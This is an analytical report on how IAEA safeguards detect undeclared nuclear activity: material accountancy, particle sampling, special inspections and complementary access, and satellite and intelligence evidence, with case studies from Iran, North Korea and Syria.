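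In May 2024 the IAEA told Iran that measurement error could not explain the material unaccounted for in the balance for the metal experiments. In August and September it said the amount was larger than it had first reported. Iran replied on 2 October that the results were "not correct" and that the accounting reports for the conversion plant "must be revised". The IAEA answered that the correction was technically sound and that reopening the conversion plant's accounts would not help resolve the problem at the laboratory. On 6 November Iran rejected the evaluation again.

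The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2024), issued later that month, said the two sides were still discussing ways to resolve the issue. By the following February, the IAEA was reporting no progress.

Iran made its fullest objection in June 2025. In its *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), it denied any imbalance at JHL, arguing that the material had been under IAEA seal and repeatedly verified since 2003. This does not answer the IAEA's point, because the experiments ended in 2000 and seals applied in 2003 cannot show what happened to the uranium before then. If the seals held, they support the IAEA, because they make it unlikely that anyone removed uranium from the waste after Iran declared it, and more likely that the declaration was wrong from the start.

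A wrong declaration is not proof of diversion. The IAEA ruled out measurement error, but other possibilities remain, including poor records from the 1990s, waste that staff threw away without recording it, and uranium that went to another site. Inspectors cannot tell these apart using the material balance. Iran was in the best position to do so, but it disputed the calculation instead of accounting for the loss.

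Even the whole 302.7 kg was only about 3% of a significant quantity of natural uranium, so a test designed to detect the loss of a significant quantity would not have flagged it. It still mattered because of what the uranium might have been used for. According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report* (2025), the IAEA's May 2025 assessment linked the uranium missing from JHL to undeclared sites that it considered part of a structured nuclear programme. Iran replied that there was no imbalance.

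The two sides were still deadlocked when attacks on Iranian nuclear facilities in June 2025 created a much larger accounting problem. In March 2026, the IAEA told its Board that Iran had neither reported on the affected facilities and their nuclear material nor given the agency access to them (IAEA, 2026).

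## What can environmental samples establish?

Inspectors can use accountancy to check only material that has been recorded. To look for unrecorded material, they collect dust, because work with uranium or plutonium releases microscopic particles that settle on floors, pipes and tools, and cleaning seldom removes all of them. Inspectors began this sampling in the 1990s, and one IAEA count puts the total at about 15,000 samples from more than 450 locations in 84 countries.

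### From the swipe to the laboratory

Inspectors usually take an environmental sample by wiping a surface with a cotton cloth 10 cm square. Wagman's *Detecting Nuclear Material Smaller Than a Pin*, an IAEA article from 2022, explains that the cloth picks up millions of dust particles and laboratories can detect less than a trillionth of a gram of nuclear material on it.

These methods are so sensitive that a particle on the sleeve of an inspector who visited an enrichment plant last week could contaminate a sample. The IAEA therefore assembles its sampling kits in a clean room and sends at least two people. Only one of them touches the cloth, while the other handles the equipment. Before they go in, they swipe their own hands and clothing so that the laboratory can recognise anything they brought with them. They also take several swipes from the same area. The procedure is weaker in hot cells,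 the shielded chambers for highly radioactive material, where the plant's operator has to collect the sample under an inspector's direction.

At the IAEA's laboratory in Seibersdorf, near Vienna, staff replace each swipe's label with a code that hides the country and place it came from. They screen the swipe for radioactivity and for elements such as uranium and plutonium, and IAEA analysts then assign it to at least two laboratories. Most of these belong to an outside network. *The IAEA Network of Analytical Laboratories (NWAL) and the Need to Expand* (Balsley, Humphrey and Baude, 2024) puts the network at 25 laboratories, from twelve member states and the European Commission. The IAEA's own laboratory can handle no more than a fifth of the environmental samples.

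The codes matter because some governments that provide laboratories also take sides in the disputes the samples are meant to settle. The IAEA sends the laboratories blind quality-control samples among the real ones to catch errors.

Analysing single particles usually takes a few days, and dissolving and analysing a whole swipe takes three to four weeks. Transport, screening and queues add to this. In June 2005 Goldschmidt (2005), who then ran the Department of Safeguards, expected one set of swipes in the Iran investigation to take about two months. The queues have since grown. According to Balsley and colleagues, the number of samples rose from about 300 to 600 a year over a decade, while the laboratory network hardly expanded. By 2024 an average sample took a month longer than in 2019. Adding laboratories is slow, since each typically needs two to five years to qualify.

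### What a particle reveals

In bulk analysis, the lab dissolves the swipe and measures how much uranium or plutonium was on it and the average mix of isotopes. That average can hide a small amount of highly enriched uranium. Suppose a swipe holds a thousand uranium particles of equal size, of which 999 are natural uranium and one is enriched to 90%. The average enrichment is about 0.8%, barely above the natural level of 0.7%. Particle analysis could find the enriched particle because it measures particles individually.

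To measure the isotopes in a single particle, a laboratory moves particles from the cloth to a small plate and fires a beam of ions at them. The beam knocks atoms out of a particle as charged fragments, and a mass spectrometer sorts these by mass and counts them. Another method first exposes the particles to neutrons. Particles containing fissile material leave tracks in a detector, so the analyst knows which ones to measure.

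The proportion of uranium-235 in a particle gives its enrichment. If that is above the highest level a state has declared, either the declaration is wrong or the particle came from somewhere else.

Uranium-236 is almost absent from nature and forms in a reactor when uranium-235 absorbs a neutron without splitting. A particle with a raised level therefore contains uranium that someone recovered from spent fuel and used again, perhaps as feed for an enrichment plant. The level varies between batches of recycled uranium, so it can also help to match a particle with a suspected source or rule that source out. In plutonium, the mix of isotopes gives an indication of how long the fuel stayed in the reactor.

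A particle's chemical form helps to identify the process that produced it. Fluorine in a uranium particle suggests that it came from uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges enrich. But particles can lose fluorine as they age, so one without fluorine may still have come from that gas.

Dating a uranium particle is possible in principle, but difficult because the sample is so small. Uranium-234 decays into thorium-230, which chemical processing removes, so the thorium that has built up shows how long ago someone last purified the uranium. A sphere of uranium oxide one micrometre across weighs about six trillionths of a gram and contains some 13 billion uranium atoms. If 1% of these are uranium-234, as in highly enriched material, fewer than 400 thorium atoms form in a year, and less enriched uranium produces fewer still. Even a good date would only show when the uranium was purified,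 and the particle could have reached the room decades later.

Inspectors also cannot tell from a particle how much material there was. "There is no quantity, absolutely, only individual particles," a diplomat said of the Iranian samples in Dawn's *HEU traces found in Iran*. A gram of uranium can shed the same particle as a tonne. Inspectors cannot tell from the isotopes who brought the particle to a place, or why. After they found processed uranium at three undeclared locations in Iran in 2019 and 2020 (IAEA, 2024), they still needed Iran to explain how it got there.

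### Two traces of depleted uranium

The same kind of trace can come from innocent activity or from a violation. In 2003 inspectors twice found depleted uranium in Tehran that was not in Iran's declared inventory.

The first trace was in samples from the hot cells of a research reactor and from a plant for making radioisotopes. Iran suggested that some of it had come from shielded containers received from abroad, which was plausible because the metal is used as shielding. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003), an August report to the Board, the agency compared the results with environmental samples from the countries Iran had named and concluded that the particles could have come from the containers.

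The second trace was in a sample of nuclear material from JHL, the laboratory with the later accounting dispute. The depleted uranium was in the form of uranium tetrafluoride, an intermediate step on the way to uranium metal or hexafluoride. Iran had repeatedly denied doing such conversion work with nuclear material, but admitted it on 19 August 2003. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2004) adds that the experiments used depleted uranium that Iran had reported in 1998 as lost during processing.

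Another inquiry from the same period stalled. Iran first said that 1.9 kg of uranium hexafluoride, missing from two cylinders, had leaked while the cylinders were stored under the roof of the reactor building. In October 2003 it admitted using the gas to test centrifuges. The contamination in the storeroom then needed another explanation, and Iran blamed leaks from other bottles. The IAEA considered this "not technically plausible", but said it could pursue the matter only if new information appeared.

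### The contaminated centrifuges

The largest test of the method began at the same time, when inspectors took baseline samples at Iran's pilot enrichment plant at Natanz between March and June 2003. Baseline samples record the dust in a plant before work starts, for comparison with later samples. Iran said it had brought no nuclear material into the plant and had never enriched uranium, so the samples should have contained no enriched particles. On 11 June the IAEA told Iran that the samples contained high-enriched uranium.

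In August Iran attributed the particles to contamination on centrifuge parts it had bought abroad. This contradicted its earlier account that Iranian engineers had developed the machines from published information and computer models. The IAEA's experts had already judged that account impossible.

The new explanation had consequences that inspectors could check. High-enriched uranium should be on the imported parts, with much less on parts made in Iran, and it should resemble uranium from the supplier's plants. By November 2004 the IAEA had taken about 300 samples where Iran had made, used or stored centrifuge parts, including the Kalaye Electric workshop in Tehran. The main results fitted Iran's explanation unevenly:

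| Result | Bearing on Iran's explanation |
|---|---|
| Imported parts carried low- and high-enriched uranium, while Iranian-made parts carried mainly low-enriched uranium | Supports it for the high-enriched uranium, but the low-enriched uranium on Iranian parts needs another source |
| Particles of about 54% were on imported parts and on rotors built from them | Supports it |
| Samples from imported parts and Kalaye reached about 70%, with almost no depleted uranium | Supports it, since enrichment on the spot would also have produced depleted uranium |
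| Particles of about 36% were mainly in one room at Kalaye and on balancing machines moved from there | Hard to explain by the parts alone |
| Many particles contained raised uranium-236, as did results from a possible country of origin, at a different level | Partial match |

Iran had made it harder to trace the particles. In February 2003 it denied inspectors access to the Kalaye workshop, and in March it refused to let them take samples there. Inspectors could not take samples until August, after Iran had renovated part of the site and moved the equipment. In October Iran admitted that it had tested centrifuges with uranium at Kalaye, though it said it had never enriched beyond 1.2%. Iran had lied about enrichment at the workshop, but its account of where the highly enriched particles came from could still be true.

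To identify the source of the contamination, inspectors needed comparison samples. In February 2004, diplomats told the Los Angeles Times (*Gaps Seen in Iran's Nuclear Disclosure*) that inspectors were confident the parts had come from Pakistan through the smuggling network of the engineer A. Q. Khan. But Pakistan had refused to provide samples of its weapons-grade uranium. By June, the Los Angeles Times reported, the IAEA had traced the parts to Pakistan, and the contamination appeared to match uranium enriched there. The 36% particles remained unexplained.

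That November the IAEA told its Board that the samples tended "on balance" to support Iran's statement about the origin of much of the contamination. It was still considering three other possibilities: secret enrichment in Iran, undeclared imports of uranium, and contaminated equipment from an unknown supplier. Information from the main supplier state suggested that not all the highly enriched particles came from there. The IAEA wanted to take its own swipe samples from that state's parts so that it would not have to rely on the state's data.

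The IAEA received centrifuge components on 21 May 2005, nearly two years after it first told Iran about the particles. The laboratories took about two months to analyse the swipes, so most of the delay was diplomatic. ElBaradei credited the progress to "the active cooperation of Pakistan" in *Introductory Statement by Director General Mohamed ElBaradei to the Board of Governors*.

The comparison strengthened the case that the high-enriched uranium came from abroad, but in November 2005 the IAEA (2005) was still analysing the sources of the low-enriched particles and of some high-enriched ones. The low-enriched particles were harder to trace because they could also have come from Iran's own experiments. Lewis (2005), an arms control analyst, reported a diplomat's prediction that the question of their origin would probably never be solved. By August 2007 the only contamination question still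 on the agenda concerned a technical university in Tehran.

The evidence for contaminated imports is good because it combines the pattern across many samples with a known supply route and material from the supplier. It does not show that every particle arrived with the imports.

### The 83.7% particles at Fordow

In the second case, Iran was openly enriching uranium, and the question was to what level. On 21 January 2023, inspectors at Fordow, an underground plant near Qom, found two cascades of IR-6 centrifuges connected in a way "substantially different" from what Iran had declared. A cascade is a group of linked centrifuges that enrich uranium in steps. BreakingNews.ie's *Uranium particles enriched to 83.7% found in Iran* reports that inspectors took samples the next day. Iran had declared enrichment up to 60%, but the samples contained particles enriched up to 83.7%, close to the 90%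 usually called weapons-grade.

The IAEA told Iran that the result was inconsistent with its declaration and asked where the particles came from. Iran replied that "unintended fluctuations" might have occurred during a transition period. The agency informed its Board on 28 February, 37 days after sampling. The New Arab's *Iran has uranium particles enriched to nearly bomb grade* quotes a passage in which the agency presented the episode as proof that it could detect changes at Iranian plants in good time. That claim seems fair, because inspectors had noticed the altered connections before any laboratory result arrived.

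Iran's explanation was physically possible, because enrichment in a cascade can rise briefly while operators change the gas flow or the connections between machines. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on Iran, thought an accidental rise to 84% unlikely and suspected a deliberate experiment that left no stockpile (FDD 2023).

A short experiment and a short accident would leave the same particles. To tell them apart, an investigator would need to know how long the higher enrichment lasted, what the operators did with the valves, and whether anyone collected the product. Swipes cannot help establish these facts, but operating records and measurements of the enriched gas can.

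The IAEA closed the matter in May 2023. According to a report quoted in Israel Hayom's *Iran reportedly convinces atomic watchdog to shut 2 inquiries on undeclared activity* (2023), it had evaluated the data and told Iran that the information was "not inconsistent" with Iran's explanation and that it had no further questions. This means the IAEA had found nothing that contradicted Iran's account, which is weaker than confirming that the rise was an accident. FDD's suspicion could still be right, but the closure counts against it because the IAEA had more data than FDD and had asked Iran about the discrepancy directly. Iran had also agreed in February to more frequent and intensive inspections at Fordow, which gave the agency a better chance of noticing another rise.

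## How does access under the Additional Protocol settle questions?

Inspectors can take samples only in places they have a right to enter, and an ordinary safeguards agreement gives them only a narrow right. On a routine inspection, they may see the plant's records and go to agreed "strategic points", such as the places where the operator measures material. On ad hoc inspections, which the IAEA uses mainly to check a state's initial report, they can also go to other locations where there are indications of nuclear material. The IAEA usually needs a stronger power to enter a building that the state says has nothing to do with its nuclear programme. Every comprehensive safeguards agreement allows special inspections for this purpose. States with an Additional Protocol also accept complementary access, which inspectors use far more often.

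### Special inspections

The NPT Briefing Book's *IAEA Safeguards* (2026) reprints the rules for special inspections from paragraphs 73 and 77 of INFCIRC/153. The IAEA may carry out a special inspection to verify a special report, which a state must send without delay if it may have lost a substantial amount of nuclear material. It may also do so if it considers the information from the state, including the state's explanations, "not adequate for the Agency to fulfil its responsibilities". A gap in the IAEA's knowledge that the state fails to fill is therefore enough, even without evidence of diversion.

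Getting access is harder, because the IAEA and the state must first consult "forthwith", and the IAEA then obtains access to additional places "in agreement with the State". If the state disagrees, the dispute goes through the settlement procedures in the safeguards agreement. The Board can cut these procedures short by calling for action it considers essential and urgent. The state therefore has no legal veto, but it can make the IAEA go to the Board before any inspector sees the place.

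### North Korea, 1992–1993

North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985, but its safeguards agreement entered into force only in April 1992. Its initial report, submitted on 4 May, listed a nearly finished reprocessing plant at Yongbyon called the Radiochemical Laboratory. North Korea said it had separated a small amount of plutonium there in 1990, in a single campaign, using damaged fuel rods from its experimental reactor.

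Inspectors sampled the plutonium that the plant had recovered and the waste. If both came from the same fuel, the traces of plutonium in the waste should have had the same mix of isotopes as the recovered plutonium. According to the *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), inconsistencies began to emerge in July 1992. The plutonium did not match the waste, and neither matched what North Korea had declared about the fuel's time in the reactor.

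Hans Blix, then the Director General, briefed the Security Council on the case the following April (IAEA, 1993). He compared the plutonium and the waste to two gloves that don't match. There should have been other waste that belonged with the declared plutonium, and other plutonium that belonged with the declared waste. The analysis suggested several reprocessing campaigns instead of one, but could not show whether the undeclared plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms.

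The missing waste was easier to look for than the plutonium. Blix pointed out that a few kilograms of plutonium take up no more room than a fist, while reprocessing leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste for each kilogram.

In September 1992 North Korea let two officials visit two places at Yongbyon. The officials concluded that one had no nuclear purpose. The other was a building under military control that appeared to have a single storey. Satellite pictures taken during its construction later showed a lower storey, hidden by landscaping, with a layout that suggested waste disposal. Other pictures showed a second suspected waste site being covered with earth, trees and shrubs that autumn.

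The IAEA first asked for another visit informally, relying on an earlier North Korean invitation to see any site. Blix said this seemed "less dramatic" than a special inspection, which the IAEA had never used at an undeclared site. Meetings in Vienna and Pyongyang and nearly two weeks of talks between inspectors and North Korean experts did not lead to access. On 9 February 1993, Blix formally requested a special inspection covering historical records and the two suspected waste sites.

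North Korea replied that the sites were military. It had already objected to the IAEA's use of information from another country. The IAEA answered that a military label did not exempt a site from inspection, and that its own samples had already cast doubt on the initial report. The point about the samples is persuasive. The pictures showed inspectors where to look, but the evidence that something was missing came from material North Korea itself had presented.

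The Secretariat showed the pictures to the Board in a closed session. On 25 February the Board decided, without a vote, that access was "essential and urgent". North Korea refused on 10 March, citing a "state of semi-war" over a military exercise by the United States and South Korea. Two days later it announced that it would leave the NPT. On 1 April, 51 days after the formal request, the Board found North Korea in non-compliance. It also found that the IAEA could not verify that no nuclear material had gone to weapons, and it reported both findings to the Security Council.

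The violations in the Director General's report are failures to cooperate and to grant access. Neither finding states that North Korea diverted plutonium. The IAEA still did not know how much plutonium was missing, but it could prove that North Korea had refused to let inspectors in. This largely explains why a question open since July ended in a finding less than two months after the formal request.

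After the finding, the IAEA told its General Conference in 1994 that it had still not obtained the access to the sites that the Board had called for. North Korea had suspended its withdrawal from the NPT a day before it was due to take effect. But in spring 1994, as UNIDIR recounts, North Korea began unloading the reactor's fuel without letting inspectors apply their standard measures. The Board concluded that this prevented the IAEA from verifying the history of the reactor core, which might have shown how much plutonium North Korea could have separated earlier. North Korea announced its withdrawal again, with effect from January 2003, and tested a nuclear device in October 2006.

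### Why special inspections became rare

The IAEA has hardly used special inspections since. Romania had asked for one itself in 1992, which is different from the IAEA demanding one that the state resists.

Some of the reasons have to be inferred. Blix's remark shows that officials saw special inspections as dramatic even before North Korea refused one. The refusal can only have strengthened that view, since North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT about a month after the request and inspectors never got their samples. A Director General who requests a special inspection must also be ready to take a refusal to the Board, where the state may have allies. A new request also looks more like an accusation the longer the IAEA goes without using special inspections.

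Special inspections may deserve a better reputation than they have. After months of inconclusive meetings, the request for one forced North Korea to give a clear answer within weeks. It did not get inspectors into the waste sites, but probably no treaty wording would have done so against the government's will.

### What complementary access allows

The Additional Protocol made access to more places an ordinary part of inspection. Article 4 allows this access for three purposes: to assure the absence of undeclared nuclear material and activities, to resolve a question or inconsistency, and to confirm that a facility is no longer in use. The purpose determines which places inspectors can visit, and the type of place determines what they can do there.

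| Purpose | Place | What inspectors may do |
|---|---|---|
| Assure absence | Any place on a declared nuclear site | Look around, take swipes, measure radiation, apply seals |
| Assure absence | Uranium mines and ore plants, and places with certain waste or with material outside normal safeguards | Look around, take swipes, count and measure material, examine records |
| Resolve a question or inconsistency | Declared research and manufacturing locations, even those without nuclear material | Look around, take swipes, measure radiation, examine production and shipping records |
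| Resolve a question or inconsistency | Any other place the IAEA names | Take swipes first, and do more only if the results leave the question open |
| Confirm closure | A decommissioned facility | Look around, take swipes, measure radiation, apply seals |

The IAEA does not need grounds for suspicion when it seeks access to assure the absence of undeclared nuclear material and activities. It may choose an ordinary storeroom on a reactor site simply because inspectors have not seen it before. But the protocol forbids it to check a state's declarations "mechanistically or systematically", so inspectors visit only a selection of places.

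When a question or inconsistency arises, the IAEA normally asks the state for an explanation first. If that does not settle the matter, inspectors can visit the place concerned. At a location the state has not declared, the rules at first let them do little more than take swipe samples. Laboratories need weeks or months to return results, so any further measurements there may have to wait for a second visit.

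The IAEA must give at least 24 hours' written notice of a visit, stating the reasons for it and what inspectors plan to do. If inspectors are already on a site for an inspection or to check its design, they can ask to see another place there with two hours' notice, or less in exceptional circumstances. The state may send officials to accompany them, provided this does not cause delay. Within 60 days of the visit, the IAEA must tell the state what it did.

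Under the protocol, the state has agreed in advance to provide access, with notice measured in hours, whereas a special inspection begins with consultations that have no fixed end. If North Korea had had a protocol in 1992, the IAEA could have asked to take swipe samples at both suspected waste sites with a day's notice. North Korea would probably still have refused, but its refusal could have come months earlier.

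The duty to provide access is weaker away from declared nuclear sites. If the state is "unable" to let inspectors into a research location, a factory or another place the IAEA has named, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the request by other means. In the last case, this can include sampling at an adjacent location. The provision is useful when a building is unsafe or belongs to an uncooperative private owner, but a government could also use it to keep inspectors out.

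### Protecting secrets

States also have legitimate reasons to limit what inspectors see. Under Article 7 of the protocol, a state can ask for *managed access*, which restricts a visit in order to protect commercial secrets, information that could help others make weapons, or the safety and security of a plant. The state can tell the IAEA in advance which places may need managed access.

Suppose inspectors want to know whether a factory that makes centrifuge parts has also tested centrifuges with uranium. Even if the company covered its machines and removed drawings from the walls, inspectors could find out by swiping the floor and ventilation ducts for uranium dust, which would not reveal how the company makes its parts.

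Restrictions under managed access must still let inspectors do what is necessary to provide credible assurance that the place contains no undeclared material or activities, including resolving the question that brought them there. The protocol has no exemption for military sites. The IAEA had made a similar offer to North Korea in March 1993, when it proposed to discuss arrangements that would ease security concerns without making the inspection less effective. Because the protocol now includes this principle, a state with a real secret can ask for restrictions instead of refusing the visit.

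The state and the inspectors can still disagree over which restrictions go too far. Only the state knows what is under the cover, so the inspectors have to judge whether the measurements they can still take would detect what they are looking for. Swipe samples can often detect uranium, but they would be of little use for working out what a piece of non-nuclear equipment was for, because inspectors would need to see it.

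### A routine visit

Complementary access is routine. World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on verification activities in 2018* gives 183 accesses for that year, about 6% of all the IAEA's verification visits, and 140 for 2017, about 5%. The IAEA made more than 3,000 verification visits in 2024, but its summary for that year does not count complementary accesses separately. If there were about as many as in 2018, the 137 states with both a comprehensive agreement and a protocol averaged a little more than one access each.

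Governments can therefore receive these visits without anyone treating them as suspects. According to the IAEA, its inspection plans use complementary access as one of the main ways to look for undeclared activities in states with the broader conclusion, the IAEA's finding that all of a state's nuclear material remains in peaceful activities. An official in such a state can open a storeroom without conceding that the IAEA had reason to doubt the declaration. If inspectors find only office furniture there, they can close the question without involving the Board, and the government has no embarrassment to explain at home. This is the protocol's main advantage over the special inspection. The published totals do not show how many visits resolved a question.

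When the IAEA names an undeclared place and asks what happened there, the question again implies an accusation. In 2019 it asked Iran about possible undeclared nuclear material and, according to the IAEA (2025), also gave Iran detailed information on which the questions were based. It then used complementary access to visit Turquzabad in 2019 and Varamin and Marivan in 2020, though Iran at first refused the 2020 visits.

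In 2025 the IAEA was still seeking explanations from Iran for the uranium particles that inspectors found on these visits. It needed records and truthful answers to trace the uranium, and the right to enter a site does not provide them.

### Where the protocol falls short

In June 2025, 47 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements had not brought an Additional Protocol into force. If one of them gives inadequate answers about an undeclared building, the IAEA can ask for a voluntary visit or resort to a special inspection, which is more confrontational. Complementary access works best in the countries that concern the IAEA least, because states choose whether to join the protocol.

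A state that does accept visits may be able to clean up before they happen. A day's notice is too short to dismantle an enrichment plant, but it may be long enough to drive a few containers away. The opportunity to explain before a visit can give the state much more warning, because the IAEA has to reveal what it is interested in. The IAEA can skip that step, but only if it realises in time that the state might clean up. Swipe samples may still pick up traces afterwards, but they are little help in working out what equipment the state has removed.

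The IAEA also needs information about where to go, because it can name any location in the country but cannot search the whole country. The protocol provides for sampling over wide areas, which might pick up traces from an unknown plant, but the IAEA may not ask for it until the Board has approved the method and its procedures. In North Korea, the samples showed that waste was missing, but the IAEA needed another country's satellite pictures to identify where it might be.

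## How far can satellite images and outside intelligence be trusted?

The IAEA must know that an undeclared building exists before it can ask to see it. When a state is hiding one, the lead usually comes from satellite images, publications, trade records or another government's intelligence service. Inspectors do not gather this information themselves, and the governments that supply intelligence are often hostile to the state it concerns.

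### Where the information comes from

Under Article VIII of the IAEA's Statute, each member should share any information it judges would help the agency, so governments decide what to hand over and when. By calling for access in North Korea in 1993, the Board in effect settled that the Secretariat may act on such information.

The IAEA can buy satellite images and read scientific journals without anyone's consent. Commercial images became useful for its work after 1999, when the first commercial satellite that could show objects about a metre across went into orbit. The Secretariat set up its own imagery unit in 2001. Its analysts also read theses, company brochures and government tenders, which may mention work that a state has not declared.

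The Additional Protocol also gives the IAEA trade data. States that have accepted it must report exports of listed equipment, such as centrifuge parts and reactor-grade graphite, and must confirm imports when the IAEA asks. If only the seller reports a shipment, the IAEA has reason to question the buyer. Most purchases are ambiguous, because the same pump can cool a reactor or supply a town with water.

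### What can be seen from above

In the sharpest commercial images, each pixel covers about 30 cm of ground. A nine-metre lorry is about 30 pixels long, so an analyst can recognise it but can't tell what it is carrying.

Images taken over several months show more than a single picture, especially during construction, when an analyst can measure the foundations and see how the rooms fit together before the roof goes on. In June 2025 the IAEA had no inspectors in North Korea, but it reported that a new building at Yongbyon resembled the enrichment plant at Kangson (UN News, *Lack of cooperation from Iran hampers nuclear checks, says atomic energy watchdog*, 2025).

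Traffic at a site shows that people are using it, but seldom shows what they are using it for. IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi said in October 2025 that there had been movement around the sites where Iran stored its enriched uranium, PBS reported. He added that this did "not imply that there is activity on enrichment", according to The Jerusalem Post.

A running reactor has to get rid of heat, so analysts look for steam, warm water in a river or melted snow on a roof. Small heat sources are hard to detect. The thermal camera on the American Landsat satellites records one temperature for each square of ground 100 metres across. A building 20 metres square fills 4% of that area, so a roof 10 degrees warmer than its surroundings raises the reading by only about 0.4 degrees. Some newer satellites do better, but a centrifuge plant gives off far less heat than a reactor and can be underground.

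The purpose of Iran's tunnels at Mount Kolang Gaz La, for example, has stayed hidden from outsiders. The Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update* (2025) cites analysts who estimate that the halls are 260 to 330 feet (80 to 100 metres) below the surface. Iran had announced a centrifuge assembly plant there, while outsiders suspected secret enrichment or a store for near-weapons-grade uranium. The depth would suit any of these uses, and the IAEA had never inspected the site.

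Even a visible change can be hard to interpret. A satellite picture from February 2026, published by The Jerusalem Post, shows a new roof over a destroyed building at Isfahan. The roof could be the start of repairs, or a cover to hide activity in the ruins from satellites. On 27 October Grossi told the Security Council that the IAEA's remote monitoring had found no sign of repair or rebuilding at the bombed Iranian sites. But "nothing replaces access to the facilities to verify the actual situation", he said, according to Arab News' *No sign Iran is rebuilding nuclear sites*.

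Analysts with better satellite images than the IAEA can buy have still misjudged what a site was for. In 1998, American intelligence agencies suspected that North Korea was building an underground reactor or reprocessing plant at Kumchang-ri, where satellites had photographed large-scale tunnelling. The United States negotiated a visit, and in May 1999 its team found an unfinished complex of empty tunnels. The State Department concluded that the layout did not suit either purpose.

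In 2011, the Associated Press reported that investigators were interested in a complex at Al-Hasakah, Syria, because its layout closely matched centrifuge plant plans that the Khan network had supplied to Libya. The complex was a cotton-spinning factory, and the arms control analyst Jeffrey Lewis and others soon published evidence that its builders had designed it as one.

### Checking what governments supply

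Intelligence can also be forged. In early 2003 the United States gave the IAEA letters that appeared to show Iraq arranging to buy uranium from Niger. The agency's staff compared the letters' format and signatures with those of genuine correspondence from Niger's government. On 7 March ElBaradei told the Security Council that the letters were not authentic.

Those letters were a crude forgery. A careful forger would get the signatures right and include details anyone can confirm from public sources. Information is therefore more credible when it fits evidence its supplier could not have arranged, such as swipe samples that inspectors took themselves or trade records from an uninvolved country. Agreement between several governments is weaker evidence than it seems, because they may all be relying on the same informant.

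The accused state has a right to explain itself, but safeguards agreements do not entitle it to see all the evidence. The Secretariat usually describes its concern and shows whatever the supplier of the information permits. Detailed disclosure gives an honest government a fair chance to answer, but it can also expose a source or forewarn a government that is hiding something. If the IAEA shows too little, the state can reasonably complain that it is being asked to disprove a claim without seeing enough of the evidence behind it.

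Critics think the IAEA trusts outside intelligence too much. Gareth Porter, an American journalist, argues that the documents about Iran's alleged weapons work were forgeries, and Robert Kelley, a former IAEA inspector, has criticised the agency's reliance on such intelligence. Iran makes the same complaint. The usual reply is that without outside information, the IAEA could check only what states choose to show it, as in Iraq before 1991. This is a good argument against refusing intelligence altogether. A supplier's hostility is a reason to check its claims, and the IAEA can reject them, as it did with the Niger letters.

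Selective disclosure is harder to deal with than forgery, because every document can be genuine. A government may pass on the plans for a project but not the memo that cancelled it, and it has little reason to inform on its allies. It may also hold information back until it is no longer much use to inspectors, as the United States did with Syria.

### The building at Dair Alzour

On 6 September 2007, Israeli aircraft destroyed a large square building near the Euphrates at Dair Alzour, in eastern Syria. Israel did not admit the raid until 2018. Syria cleared the ruins within weeks and put up another building on the site.

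American officials said nothing in public about the target until 24 April 2008, when they briefed Congress and the press and shared their information with the IAEA. They had photographs taken inside the building during construction, and said it was a gas-cooled, graphite-moderated reactor built with North Korean help, like the one at Yongbyon. Such a reactor runs on natural uranium and is well suited to making plutonium. They were highly confident that it was a reactor but much less confident that it was for weapons, because they had found no plant to extract the plutonium. ElBaradei complained that the United States had withheld the information and that Israel had bombed the site before inspectors could look at it.

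Syria said the building had been an ordinary military one and the photographs were fabricated. It let inspectors visit once, in June 2008. Their swipe samples contained particles of chemically processed natural uranium, although Syria had declared no nuclear material there. Syria said the particles came from the Israeli missiles. The IAEA considered this unlikely because the particles' isotopes, chemistry and shape did not match uranium munitions, which normally use depleted uranium.

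The agency also asked about Syria's purchases of pumps, graphite and barite, a mineral used in radiation shielding. Syria said the pumps were for water supply, the graphite for the steel industry and the barite for hospitals. Each answer was plausible on its own, but a gas-cooled reactor would need all three.

Syria refused a second visit to Dair Alzour and would not let inspectors into three other places possibly connected to it. Satellite images showed landscaping and the removal of large containers at those places shortly after the IAEA asked to visit them. The IAEA asked Israel and other states for more information, and for permission to show it to Syria.

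In May 2011 Yukiya Amano, by then Director General, reported that the building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared. He based this judgement on the building's size and layout, the capacity to pump river water to it, the particles and the purchases, as well as the photographs. The IAEA (2025) later repeated it. On 9 June 2011 the Board found Syria in non-compliance by 17 votes to 6, with 11 abstentions, and reported the country to the Security Council, which took no action.

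The best-informed critic was Yousry Abushady, a former senior IAEA inspector who knew this type of reactor well. In a 2017 article published by Porter, Abushady argued that the building was too low, that the site had no cooling tower and too few supporting buildings, and that the samples contained no graphite. American officials had said much of the reactor was underground and that it drew its cooling water from the river. The IAEA could not settle the argument because Syria had cleared the site and kept inspectors out.

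### What Syria's new government disclosed

The case had stalled until 2024, when Syria, still under Bashar al-Assad, let the IAEA take environmental samples at three locations the agency thought were connected with Dair Alzour. According to an agency report quoted by SpaceWar, samples from one of them contained a significant number of processed natural uranium particles. By the time the report came out in September 2025, rebels had overthrown Assad, and the new authorities said they had no information that might explain the particles.

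The Syrian authorities agreed in June 2025 to open four locations to inspectors, including Dair Alzour (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Gains Access to Former Syrian Nuclear Sites*). On 17 July 2026 they wrote to the IAEA about a site that Syria had never declared. Grossi told reporters that inspectors who went there in August had to "tear down walls" to reach the material (Liechtenstein, 2026, *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says*). The material was about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, or some seven significant quantities.

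Grossi's team also visited Dair Alzour, which the IAEA had last accessed in 2008. In *Syria site infrastructure 'consistent with nuclear reactor'*, Zappei (2026) quotes the confidential report that followed on 1 September. Excavation had uncovered cooling infrastructure that the agency judged consistent with a reactor's, and Syria had made the fuel at an undeclared plant. Fuel rods accounted for 55 of the 73 tonnes, and the rest was scrap and waste. Inspectors found nothing at two other locations but were still waiting for their sample results.

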